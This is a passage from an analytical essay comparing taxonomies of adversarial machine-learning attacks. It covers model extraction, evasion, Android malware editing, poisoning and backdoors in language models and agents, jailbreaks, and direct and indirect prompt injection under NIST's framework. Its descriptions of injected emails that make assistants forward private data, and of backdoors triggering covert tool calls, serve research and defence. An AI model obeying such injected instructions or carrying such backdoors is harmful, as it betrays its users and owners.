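| The chosen token only | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Hiding the log-probabilities made the attack need about fifteen times as many queries but didn't stop it.

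Recovering the last layer cost $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage, and showed that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. For two versions of GPT-3.5, the researchers recovered only the width, which cost $200 and $800. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost about $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI had permitted the tests and confirmed all the widths, but asked the researchers not to publish those for GPT-3.5.

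OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings might leak the same information, but they see no obvious way to extract more than one layer, and they say that knowing this layer has no immediate practical consequences. An attacker who spent a few thousand dollars would therefore have gone from black-box to grey-box by NIST's definition, while being able to do little more than before.

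### Three attackers who are hard to place

The table applies the schemes to three situations that are common with language models.

| What the attacker has | Biggio and Roli | NIST | Gaps on the FAIL dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model, without its training data | None of the four levels | Grey-box in general, white-box for evasion | Instances |
| The public model from which a company fine-tuned a closed one | Limited knowledge, surrogate data | Grey-box | Instances, and part of Algorithm |
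| Full knowledge of a model, but not of the filter around it | Perfect knowledge, if θ describes only the model | Grey-box | Features and Algorithm |

The publisher of an *open-weight model* releases its parameters but usually not its training data. Attacks on such a model are grey-box under NIST's general definition, but NIST's section on evasion requires only knowledge of the architecture and parameters for a white-box attack. Which definition is more sensible depends on the attacker's goal. The training data would add little to what the parameters already provide for evasion, but membership inference aims to find out whether a particular record is in that data. An attacker with perfect knowledge in Biggio and Roli's sense would already have the training set and could look the record up, so a membership inference attack can never be white-box in that sense.

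A company that *fine-tunes a public model* continues the model's training on its own data and may keep the resulting parameters secret. An attacker who has the public model counts as having limited knowledge with surrogate data, as does one who knows only the architecture and trains a surrogate from scratch. The hat on ŵ marks both sets of parameters as estimates without showing that one may be far better than the other. The cosine that Demontis and colleagues used would be a better measure, and it should be close to 1 if fine-tuning changed the model only a little. Carlini and colleagues mention an extreme case from 2021, in which Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues extracted a private last layer on top of a public network. An attacker who doesn't know which public model the company used could narrow down the candidates by finding the model's width, since fine-tuning normally leaves it unchanged.

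An attacker who knows the model but not the filter is the hardest to classify. Biggio and Roli's θ describes a single classifier and has no entry for a separate filter. NIST's white-box attacker also knows the defences, so this attacker doesn't count as white-box. Suciu and colleagues place a similar defence, which simplifies inputs and tries to detect adversarial ones, on both the feature and algorithm dimensions. It may be simplest to treat the model and filter together as the target, and the known model as a surrogate for them. An attack prepared on the model alone may then fail to transfer. How soon the attacker learns about the filter depends on access. An attacker who is told when the filter has blocked something can probe its limits one query at a time, but can't easily tell whether to work on the model or the filter if both give the same refusal.

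## What the attacker can change, and at which stage

However much an attacker knows about a model, an attack still means changing something. At test time that is the input, and most research on evasion limits the change in the same way. The attacker receives an input picked at random from the test data and may move it by no more than a small distance ε. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call these the standard rules and find them in well over fifty papers. Those papers usually judge a defence by a single number:

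error under attack = share of test inputs for which *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*

Here *y* is the right label, and δ is the most harmful change within ε that the researchers could find.

### Why the changes are usually small

The limit on the size of the change, inherited from Szegedy and colleagues, is convenient. A tiny change cannot alter what a picture shows, so nobody has to check the label again, and a computer can measure the distance between the original and the altered picture.

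But distance is a poor guide to what people notice. A picture 100 pixels square might be made of black and white vertical stripes one pixel wide. Shifting it sideways by one pixel reverses the colour of every pixel, which is an ℓ2 distance of 25,500, yet hardly anyone would see a difference. Pasting a black square 20 pixels wide onto the stripes changes only 200 pixels, a distance of about 3,600, and everyone would see it.

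Gilmer and colleagues also ask which real attackers have to follow the standard rules. They sort attackers by what they are allowed to submit and look for a plausible example of each type.

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
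| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Someone banned from a building disguises their face to get past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required message or function | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

A pirate copying a televised match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers want the match and will put up with a bad copy. A spammer has no original to stay close to and can design a picture from scratch. Attackers would often benefit from being harder to notice, but Gilmer and colleagues found no product or service where the change had to be undetectable for the attack to work. They describe their scenarios as sketches, so such a case may exist.

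An attack's class often depends on who is there to notice it. Someone who plays a hidden command to a voice assistant needs a recording that sounds innocent if the owner is in the room, but in an empty house the recording can sound like anything. Two people could therefore classify the same recording differently unless they agree on the setting.

The altered stop sign, the most common example in the literature, is a weak one by this standard. An attacker who wants cars to miss a sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

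An attacker who is free to crop and repaint a picture can also make tiny changes, so a model that fails against tiny changes fails against this attacker too. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a stronger attacker can always imitate a weaker one. Resistance to small changes is therefore necessary for security but not sufficient. It may also make a detector misread ordinary signs more often, and they doubt that anyone should want such a detector, even if it withstands invisible changes.

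### Malware that still has to run

Gilmer and colleagues object in particular to studies of malware detectors that limit how many of the detector's features the attacker may change. Malware writers care whether the program works, and think about the features only when it helps them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalised this objection in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The *problem space* contains the real objects, such as programs, and the *feature space* contains the lists of numbers that a detector computes from them. An attacker can find a list of numbers that would fool the detector but have no program that produces it.

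The scheme has four constraints, which Pierazzi and colleagues then applied to an attack of their own on Android malware detectors.

| Constraint | What the attacker must specify | The Android attack |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Which edits are possible | Add code from harmless apps, and remove nothing |
| Preserved semantics | What the object must still do | The added code never runs, so the malware behaves as before |
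| Plausibility | What must look real to a person inspecting it | The code comes from real apps, and the altered apps install and start |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Which clean-up steps the change must survive | Removal of redundant code |

Preserved semantics resembles Gilmer and colleagues' content constraint, and plausibility resembles their non-suspicious class. Malware that has to work and also get past a human analyst needs both, so it doesn't fit neatly into a list that treats them as alternatives. Pierazzi and colleagues avoid this problem by imposing all four constraints at once. Their constraints also help identify weak attacks. An earlier attack by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues only added entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares what the app uses, and a tool that looks for unused permissions could remove those entries.

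Real edits also have *side effects*. If *x* is the original list of features, δ the change the attacker wants and η the unwanted extras, the altered program has the features

*x* + δ + η

Suppose a detector scores an app at 1.0 and labels anything above zero as malware. Adding a feature with a weight of −1.2 would lower the score to −0.2. But the code that provides it needs a library with a weight of +0.4, so the score ends at 0.2 and the detector still catches the app. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack does. The converse holds if the attacker can also make any permitted feature change exactly in the real object, which is normally possible with pixels but not with programs.

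Pierazzi and colleagues tested the attack on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malware. The targets were Drebin and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attacker knew everything about both. Every altered app evaded detection, usually after less than 100 seconds of code editing. This result excludes apps on which the editing software crashed, which the researchers attributed to bugs in a research prototype, so an attacker using the same tool would sometimes fail.

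Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features than evading plain Drebin, but the finished apps differed little in their overall statistics from those that evaded plain Drebin. Counting changed features had therefore made Sec-SVM look safer than it was. Sec-SVM also detected fewer of the 5,952 unaltered malware samples in the test, catching 4,108 compared with 5,330 for plain Drebin.

### Three kinds of poisoning

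*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) starts its account of attacks on training with who does the training. In *training from scratch*, the victim trains the model but collects data from outside sources that an attacker may have tampered with. In *fine-tuning*, the victim downloads a trained network and uses the collected data to train a new classifier on top of it. In *model training*, the victim gives the data to an outside firm and gets back a finished model. A malicious firm controls the whole procedure, but the victim can still check the model's accuracy before accepting it.

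They then divide the attacks into three classes. An *indiscriminate* attack makes the model worse at everything. A *targeted* attack makes it fail on particular inputs that the attacker doesn't alter, such as the stop sign at one crossing. A *backdoor* attack makes it fail on any input that carries the trigger. Each is a version of the bilevel problem in Biggio and Roli's review, with *w*⋆ again standing for the parameters learned from the poisoned data. Only the attacker's objective differs:

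indiscriminate: maximise loss(*D_val*, *w*⋆)

targeted: minimise loss(*D_val*, *w*⋆) + loss(*D_target*, *w*⋆)

backdoor: minimise loss(*D_val*, *w*⋆) + loss(*D_target* with trigger, *w*⋆)

*D_val* is clean data with the right labels, and *D_target* holds the attacker's target inputs with the wrong labels the attacker wants. In the last two lines, the first term keeps the model accurate on everything else, so the victim has less reason to suspect an attack.

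The class of attack partly determines where it can happen.

| | Training from scratch | Fine-tuning | Outsourced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Indiscriminate** (availability) | Yes | Possible, but no published attack | No, because the victim would notice the errors |
| **Targeted** (integrity) | Yes | Yes | No example in the survey |
| **Backdoor** (integrity) | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the earliest attacks were of this kind |

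Sponge poisoning is an exception to the "no" in the top row. It slows the model without changing its accuracy, so it can pass the victim's check.

What the poisoner may do to each example matters as well. A *label-flip* attack changes only labels. A *clean-label* attack leaves the labels correct and slightly alters the examples, in case a person checks them. One way to do this is *feature collision*. If φ(*x*) is the list of features that a network computes from *x*, the attacker takes an example *x* of the wanted class and looks for a small change δ that minimises

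‖φ(*x* + δ) − φ(*z*)‖²

where *z* is the target. To the network, the altered example then looks like the target, so the target tends to get the same label. This works well if the victim keeps φ fixed and trains only the last layer, but it may fail if the victim trains the whole network from scratch and φ changes. A defender who only knows that the attacker can add correctly labelled pictures cannot say how dangerous that is without also knowing the training scenario.

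The 2006 taxonomy put all of this into one category, "causative", without distinguishing someone who slips a few pictures into a public collection from a contractor who trains the entire model. The survey separates them and records whether the attacker has to act again at test time. But it ties indiscriminate attacks to availability and targeted ones to integrity, which merges two axes that the 2006 taxonomy kept separate. The focused attack on SpamBayes, which made the filter block one chosen email, was a targeted availability attack under the 2006 scheme. Cinà and colleagues would presumably call it a targeted integrity attack, since the rest of the mail is unaffected.

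They also leave privacy out of their overview because they knew of no poisoning attack that violated it. However, two of them, Biggio and Roli, had helped describe the planted PDF files of 2014.

### Backdoors, which need two stages

The grid in Biggio and Roli's review has one row for each stage, but a backdoor attacker has to act at both. In their stop-sign example, the attacker plants the behaviour during training and later has to trigger it by putting a mark on a real sign, which would have no effect on a network without the backdoor.

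Under the 2006 taxonomy, planting a backdoor is causative and using it is exploratory. If one company trains the model and another runs it, each sees only half of the attack, and a count of incidents by stage could include the same attack twice. Biggio and Roli class backdoors as training-time attacks, which is reasonable because the trigger is harmless without the planted behaviour. However, someone responsible only for the running system would then not find backdoors among the attacks listed for their stage. Cinà and colleagues keep the two halves together by including the test-time trigger in their definition.

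Even so, their definition assumes that the attacker supplies the trigger. Of the three kinds they describe, a *patch* trigger covers a few neighbouring pixels, a *functional* trigger spreads a faint pattern over the whole picture, and a *semantical* trigger is something meaningful, such as sunglasses or a smile. Many people wear sunglasses, so someone other than the attacker could supply a semantical trigger by accident. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, mention a more troubling possibility, a backdoor in a language model that responds to the way a particular social group writes. The victims would then set it off with their own prompts, and the attacker would do nothing at test time. Recording who acts at each stage would be more accurate than assigning the attack to one stage.

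### Attacks through a borrowed model or a shared one

An attacker who tampers with a pre-trained model finishes before the victim starts training, so "training stage" could mean the attacker's training or the victim's. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, call the public model the teacher and the model trained from it the student. An attacker can retrain a teacher to contain a backdoor and upload it as the genuine version. Students are likely to inherit the backdoor, because ordinary retraining barely changes the layers they copy from the teacher.

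If an attacker edits the parameters of a finished model and the victim then fine-tunes it, the attack falls between two scenarios in the survey by Cinà and colleagues. In the fine-tuning scenario, the victim may download a network from an untrusted source, but the attacker can tamper only with the data. In the outsourced-training scenario, the attacker controls the model, but the victim doesn't train it further. Editing a finished model's parameters also fits none of the three training-time capabilities that Rezaei and Liu list: adding data, modifying data and interfering with the learning algorithm.

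*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, lists data poisoning, backdoors and supply-chain attacks separately. These categories describe an attack's method, result and delivery route respectively, so one attack can belong to all three. For example, an attacker might use poisoned data to plant a backdoor and then publish the model for download. Because the categories overlap, the list is useful for checking that nothing is missing but unsuitable for counting attacks.

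In *federated learning*, several participants, such as phones, train a shared model on data that never leaves them. In each round, a central server sends out the current model, the participants train it on their own data and return updates to its parameters, and the server combines the updates. A malicious participant can send a malicious update directly, without poisoning any data. Rezaei and Liu report that one attacker brought the shared model to 100% accuracy on a backdoor task in a single round. The server cannot inspect the data behind the updates because it receives only the updates.

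The participant also receives the model in every round, so it has white-box access during training. Rezaei and Liu describe an attack in which a participant uses this access to reconstruct examples resembling another participant's data, and sends updates that make the model memorise more of that data. Neither "exploratory" nor "causative" covers this privacy attack, because the attacker both reads the model and alters it during training. The server may also be the attacker, following the protocol honestly while trying to recover private data from the updates.

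Timing within the training stage also matters. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), a malicious participant helps with post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The target was a small model with a billion parameters. When the attacker added the backdoor a little at a time, it worked up to 94% of the time, and about 60% of the time after a final round of safety training. Safety training erased the backdoor if the attacker added all of it at the beginning.

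### How many poisoned documents are enough?

Early studies of poisoned language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises one in which poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough for three of four kinds of attack to survive post-training. Larger models train on more data, so an attacker would have to poison much more text to reach 0.1%, and the attack seems to get harder as models grow.

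Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents constant. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random and repeated each setting three times, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

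They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase in perplexity of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every size, while 100 documents were not enough. The table compares the 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, with what an attacker would need to reach 0.1% using documents of the same length.

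| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, using between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. A formula fitted to the results gives the success rate for β poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*:

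success rate ≈ 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, a success rate of 80% requires about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 (3%), or about 34 among 100,000 (0.034%). Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs still depends on how the model is trained. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to switch to German after a trigger, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). In another test, packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, and a simulated round of alignment training almost removed one from a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The researchers didn't test whether the gibberish backdoors would survive realistic post-training.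 In its summary, Anthropic limits the claim to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects.

### Share, count or effort

Cinà and colleagues grade a poisoner's capability by the share of the training set the poisoner can alter: up to 10%, up to 30%, or more than 30%. All the pretraining attacks in the table above fall into the lowest grade, and so would one that needed 9% of the data. The grades suited small image collections, but they are almost no help in judging whether an attack on a large language model is feasible.

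The poisoned share of the training data is still a suitable measure for some kinds of poisoning. Kearns and Li's limit is a fraction, and in Barreno and colleagues' moving sphere the number of attack points grows in proportion to the number of honest ones. In both cases the poison competes with the clean data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also uses the poisoning rate to study how a model's overall quality declines. Clean data almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, however, so they rarely contradict what the model learns from the poison. This is probably why adding more clean data has so little effect on backdoors. A taxonomy could sensibly measure indiscriminate attacks by share and backdoors by count.

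*SilentCall* (2026) supports the view that planting a backdoor depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, but it shows that 250 isn't a general threshold. It fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to plant a backdoor that makes an agent call a tool without the user's knowledge. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Share still mattered because the harmless examples teach the model to behave normally without the trigger, so the backdoor no longer stays hidden if poisoned examples outnumber them.

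*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that backdoors that make an agent misbehave survived post-training when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. Both shares are larger than the 0.00016% that was enough to make the 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish. Harmful actions may take more examples to learn than gibberish does, or post-training may have removed what the model had learned. These were single runs, and they don't show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters, because lowering one in a given corpus also lowers the other.

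The poisoned share also depends on which set of examples it is measured against. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse was enough for a success rate above 90%. Those 90 examples made up less than 0.4% of the whole fine-tuning set. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that there is no limit on the share if the attacker is the company building the model.

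Neither measure reflects how hard it is to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines an attacker who posts comments on public web pages and hopes that a later training set will include them. The estimated chance of inclusion is 0.13% per page, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would have to post on about 190,000 pages. To allow for a lower chance, the paper gives a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which is within reach of automated commenting. Other routes are cheaper. By one estimate, an attacker could have spent about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, by changing the content at web addresses it listed.

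## Generative models and the NIST taxonomy

The schemes of 2006 and 2018 sort attacks on classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model writes text, and most requests have many acceptable answers, so it is often unclear what counts as a wrong answer. NIST's report on adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, keeps the older categories for classifiers and adds a second, overlapping set for models that generate text, pictures or other content.

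### A voluntary standard

Apostol Vassilev of NIST wrote the first edition (January 2024) with Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of Robust Intelligence. Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute and Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute joined them for the March 2025 edition. Both editions are voluntary guidance, though Vassilev's conference slides, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (2025), call the report "a foundational standard".

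NIST says it wants "a standard terminology for adversarial attacks on ML that unifies existing work", and it has partly succeeded. For example, it notes that security engineers would normally say "confidentiality" where researchers in this field say "privacy", then adopts "privacy" for both people's data and confidential details of the model. But it still uses "targeted" in two senses. In targeted evasion, the attacker chooses which wrong class the model predicts, while targeted poisoning aims at a few chosen samples. Papernot and colleagues had already differed from Biggio and Roli in the same way.

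The generative half changed most between the editions. The 2024 edition discusses a class called "abuse" under indirect prompt injection. The 2025 edition renames the class "misuse" and discusses it mainly under attacks by the model's own user. Vassilev told SC Media that the change was meant "to handle a wider range of exploits" and to match other standards (*NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*).

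The 2025 edition also adds sections on agents and benchmarks, and a numbered index of attacks. It drops a heading on deserialisation, a flaw that lets a downloaded model file run code on the computer that opens it. NIST now limits its supply-chain coverage to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and deserialisation attacks don't. Vassilev still warned about deserialisation in his slides, so the omission doesn't mean NIST thinks the danger has passed.

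NIST announced in 2025 that it had "finalized" the guidelines, but Vassilev's slides describe the report as "maintained annually" and allow for an edition dated 202X. In November 2026, NIST's web page for the report still listed no later edition.

### Five dimensions and two branches

NIST classifies attacks along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The taxonomy first divides systems by type into predictive AI, which includes classifiers and other models that predict a label or number, and generative AI, which includes models that produce content.

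| | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals** | Availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise | The same three, and misuse enablement |
| **Capabilities** | Training data control, model control, testing data control, label limit, source code control, query access | Training data control, model control, query access, resource control |

The three shared goals are mostly familiar from the earlier schemes. NIST defines an availability breakdown as disrupting other users' "timely and reliable access" to a system. "Timely" covers sponge examples, which have their own entry, and "reliable" presumably covers poisoning that makes a model wrong about everything. Privacy is broader for generative models than for classifiers, because the attacker may want something the model reads while running, such as a company's documents or the system prompt. NIST cites a study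 in which a few fixed queries extracted more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

Label limit is an odd entry in the list of capabilities because it is a restriction on the attacker, who cannot choose the labels of poisoned examples. The generative branch omits label limit, source code control and testing data control. Omitting source code control looks like a gap, since an attacker could tamper with the code that trains a language model, just as with the code that trains a classifier.

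Someone who evades a classifier changes the whole input, but the input to a language model often comes from several sources: the company writes the system prompt, the user writes a request, and strangers may have written the web pages or emails that the model reads. NIST therefore in effect splits testing data control in two, distinguishing an attacker who can send requests (query access) from one who can only alter what the model will read (resource control).

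The border between the predictive and generative branches is not always clear. Suppose a company uses a language model as its spam filter, and a spammer adds a sentence to an advertisement telling the model to treat the message as legitimate. This is evasion in the predictive branch, because the spammer has changed an input so that a classifier gets it wrong. It is also indirect prompt injection in the generative branch, because a third party has placed instructions in a document. NIST acknowledges that people use generative models for predictive tasks, but doesn't say which branch then applies. Its examples of evasion in the predictive branch include a chatbot jailbreak in which the user draws a forbidden word with keyboard characters.

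### The jailbreak, and misuse as a goal

In a jailbreak, a user gets a chatbot to provide something its owner has trained it to refuse, for example by rewording the request. The attack gets around the owner's policy on how people may use the model. It lacks most of what defines evasion. There is no wrong label, and the answer may be accurate. There is usually no original input that the prompt has to resemble. The user is the attacker, so the user isn't deceived or harmed.

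NIST defines misuse enablement as deliberately circumventing "technical restrictions" that the owner has placed on the system's use. These restrictions include system prompts and training the model to refuse. Owners forbid different things, but users get round the restrictions in similar ways, so NIST can classify the methods without listing every kind of forbidden output.

The taxonomy could arguably have covered jailbreaks without a new goal. In the generative branch, an integrity violation makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that suits the attacker, which is what happens when a model answers a request it should have refused. The stronger argument for a separate goal is that it helps a defender identify the attacker. An owner can ban a user who keeps trying to jailbreak a model, and NIST lists banning among the possible responses. But if a stranger's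 document has misled the model, the user is usually the victim, so banning the user would make no sense.

The definition depends heavily on the word "technical". If a shop uses a system prompt to restrict its chatbot to questions about its products, a pupil who gets the chatbot to do some homework has committed a misuse violation, even though nobody is much harmed. Someone who gets dangerous instructions from an unrestricted model has not committed one, and neither has someone who breaks a rule that appears only in the terms of service, because neither circumvented a technical barrier. Membership of the class therefore shows that a safeguard failed, but indicates little about how serious the consequences are.

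Some misuse doesn't involve a prompt. In *fine-tuning circumvention*, the attacker trains a model further until it stops refusing requests, either through a service the owner offers or on a downloaded copy. An attack on a downloaded copy runs on the attacker's own computer, so the owner may never find out.

NIST uses three overlapping terms for attacks that users make through prompts. A *direct prompting attack* is any attack by the system's main user through its inputs. *Direct prompt injection* is the subset in which the user's text is added to more trusted instructions, such as the system prompt, and overrides them. A *jailbreak* is a direct prompting attack meant to get round restrictions on output. A user who extracts the system prompt has therefore made a direct prompting attack but hasn't necessarily jailbroken the model. NIST also lists jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect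 prompt injection, which doesn't fit these definitions, because the attacker in an indirect injection isn't the main user.

NIST also sorts direct prompting techniques by how the attacker finds a working prompt: by automated search, by hand, or with a second model that writes and refines attempts. It traces the manual techniques to two weaknesses. In one, the model's training to be helpful and follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. In the other, which NIST calls mismatched generalisation, the model can process a form of input that its safety training did not cover, such as a less common language. The second explanation helps a defender more because it suggests where to look for gaps in the training data.

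### The injected document, and resource control

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise some emails, and one of them contains instructions addressed to the assistant. The person who sent it has no account on the system, has not touched the training data and may never see the summary. If the assistant follows the instructions, this is *indirect prompt injection*. None of the six predictive capabilities describes the sender well. Testing data control comes closest, but the sender controls only part of the input.

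NIST traces the problem to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. A language model receives the owner's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of text. NIST compares this to SQL injection, in which a database executes text typed into a web form as a command.

The injected instructions can serve any of the three older goals. In a breach of availability, they might tell the model to carry out a long task before answering, or forbid it to use its search tool. In a breach of integrity, they make it summarise a source wrongly or recommend a fraudulent product. In a breach of privacy, they make it forward private emails. NIST also describes a mixed case, in which the model persuades the user to reveal information and then passes it on. Some injections spread themselves by telling an email assistant to send the same message to everyone in the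 user's contacts.

One variety is called *knowledge base poisoning*. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and gives the model those that seem relevant. An attacker who adds a document to the collection can influence every later answer that uses it. NIST cites work in which a single document was enough to achieve several different aims. No training is involved, so this isn't poisoning in the usual sense, but the document stays in place and affects many users, as a poisoned training example would. The old axis of influence separates attacks that alter the model from those that only query it, so it would group this attack with evasion despite the resemblance to poisoning.

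Who gave an instruction also affects how organisations record incidents. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies issued practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, even though the instruction came from an attacker. An agent that leaks a file because of an injected email would therefore fall into a different category from one that leaks it unprompted, though the owner might see the same leak.

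### Both attacks as optimisation problems

Biggio and Roli's equation (1) selects, from the altered samples Φ(*D_c*) that an attacker can produce, those that score highest on a measure *A* of the attacker's success, given the attacker's knowledge θ. Most of it can be rewritten for language models. Let *M* be the model, *s* the system prompt and *y* the output. A jailbreaker chooses a prompt *p*:

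jailbreak: maximise the average of *J*(*y*), with *y* = *M*(*s*, *p*), over all *p* in *P*

Here *P* is the set of prompts that the interface accepts, and *J* scores how fully the output provides what the owner forbids. The average is necessary because most language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time.

For indirect injection, let *u* be the user's request and *d* the attacker's document:

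indirect injection: maximise the average of *G*(*y*), with *y* = *M*(*s*, *u*, *d*), over all *d* in *R*

*R* is the set of documents the attacker can put where the system may read them, and *G* measures how well the output, including any action the model takes, serves the attacker. This average also runs over the requests users might make, because the attacker must write the document without knowing them. If the system never retrieves the document, *d* is empty and *G* is zero.

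| Term in the 2018 scheme | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Starting samples *D_c* | Usually none | The document before tampering, if it has to keep looking genuine |
| Permitted changes Φ | Any prompt the interface accepts | Any text the attacker can get into the system's sources |
| Distance from the original | No meaning, unless the prompt disguises a particular request | Matters only if a person may inspect the document |
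| True label | None, replaced by the owner's policy | None, replaced by what the user wanted |
| Knowledge θ | Must include the system prompt and any filters | Must also include users' likely requests and how the system finds documents |
| Measure of success *A* | *J*, which needs a judge | *G*, which needs an agreed aim |

Of the ideas in the earlier taxonomies, the search for adversarial inputs carries over best to generative models. NIST describes jailbreaks that attackers find with gradients, much as they would find adversarial images, and some of these transfer from open models to closed ones. Attacks can also still be classified by what the attacker knows, but there are now more things to know.

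For generative models, the distance between an attack and an original input mostly loses its meaning. The exception is a jailbreak that draws a word in keyboard characters to disguise a request the model would refuse if it were written plainly. NIST describes the distance in meaning between the disguised and plain prompts as "precisely zero", though they share almost no characters. This is what Gilmer and colleagues called a content-preserving change, so such a jailbreak does have an original, the plain request, and must keep its meaning.

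The measure of success changes most for language models. An evader can calculate Ω, the margin between two classes, from the classifier's scores. No score inside a language model shows whether an answer breaks the owner's policy, so the attacker needs a substitute measure. Some searches maximise the chance that the reply opens with agreement, and others use a second model as a judge. A reply can open with agreement and then contain nothing useful, and a judge can be wrong, so a high score doesn't prove that the attack worked. Researchers who measure jailbreaks have the same problem.

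An average success rate can also mislead a defender. Suppose a jailbreak works one time in five. If the attempts are independent, a user who sends it ten times has a probability of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, of succeeding at least once. Φ limits what each prompt may contain but not how many times the user may try, so a realistic threat model also has to state the number of attempts.

How often an assistant retrieves an injected document can matter more than how often the injection works once retrieved. Suppose an assistant retrieves one version of a page for 20% of typical requests, and the injection works on 90% of those, so it succeeds on 18% of all requests. A second version that works only half the time, but which the assistant retrieves for 60% of requests, succeeds on 30%. The 2018 account of evasion has no equivalent to this retrieval step, because a classifier always processes the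 input it is given.

### Testing the numbered index

NIST gives each attack in its index an identifier that begins with "NISTAML", which the table leaves out.

| Heading | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Availability (.01)** | Model poisoning .011, clean-label poisoning .012, data poisoning .013, energy-latency .014 | Data poisoning .013, indirect prompt injection .015, prompt injection .018 |
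| **Integrity (.02)** | Clean-label poisoning .012, clean-label backdoor .021, evasion .022, backdoor poisoning .023, targeted poisoning .024, black-box evasion .025, model poisoning .026 | Data poisoning .013, indirect prompt injection .015, prompt injection .018, backdoor poisoning .023, targeted poisoning .024, misaligned outputs .027 |
| **Privacy (.03)** | Model extraction .031, reconstruction .032, membership inference .033, property inference .034 | Indirect prompt injection .015, prompt injection .018, backdoor poisoning .023, membership inference .033, prompt extraction .035, leaking information from user interactions .036, training data attacks .037, data extraction .038, compromising connected resources .039 |
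| **Misuse (.04)** | No heading | Prompt injection .018 |
| **Supply chain (.05)** | Model poisoning .051 | Model poisoning .051 |

The 36 entries have only 23 different numbers. Prompt injection appears under all four generative goals and indirect prompt injection under three. NIST explains that it lists some classes more than once "because the same attack technique can be used to achieve different attacker goals".

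This answer works up to a point. If the headings are goals and the entries are techniques, a technique can belong under several headings without confusion, as a knife can appear in lists of both kitchen tools and weapons. But the number then identifies only the technique, so an incident reported as ".018" could be a jailbreak, a stolen system prompt or something else. The number may even mislead, because the first two digits normally show the goal, and .018 looks like an availability attack. Misuse has no numbers of its own. A clear incident report would have to give both the heading and the entry, for instance ".04 by means of .018".

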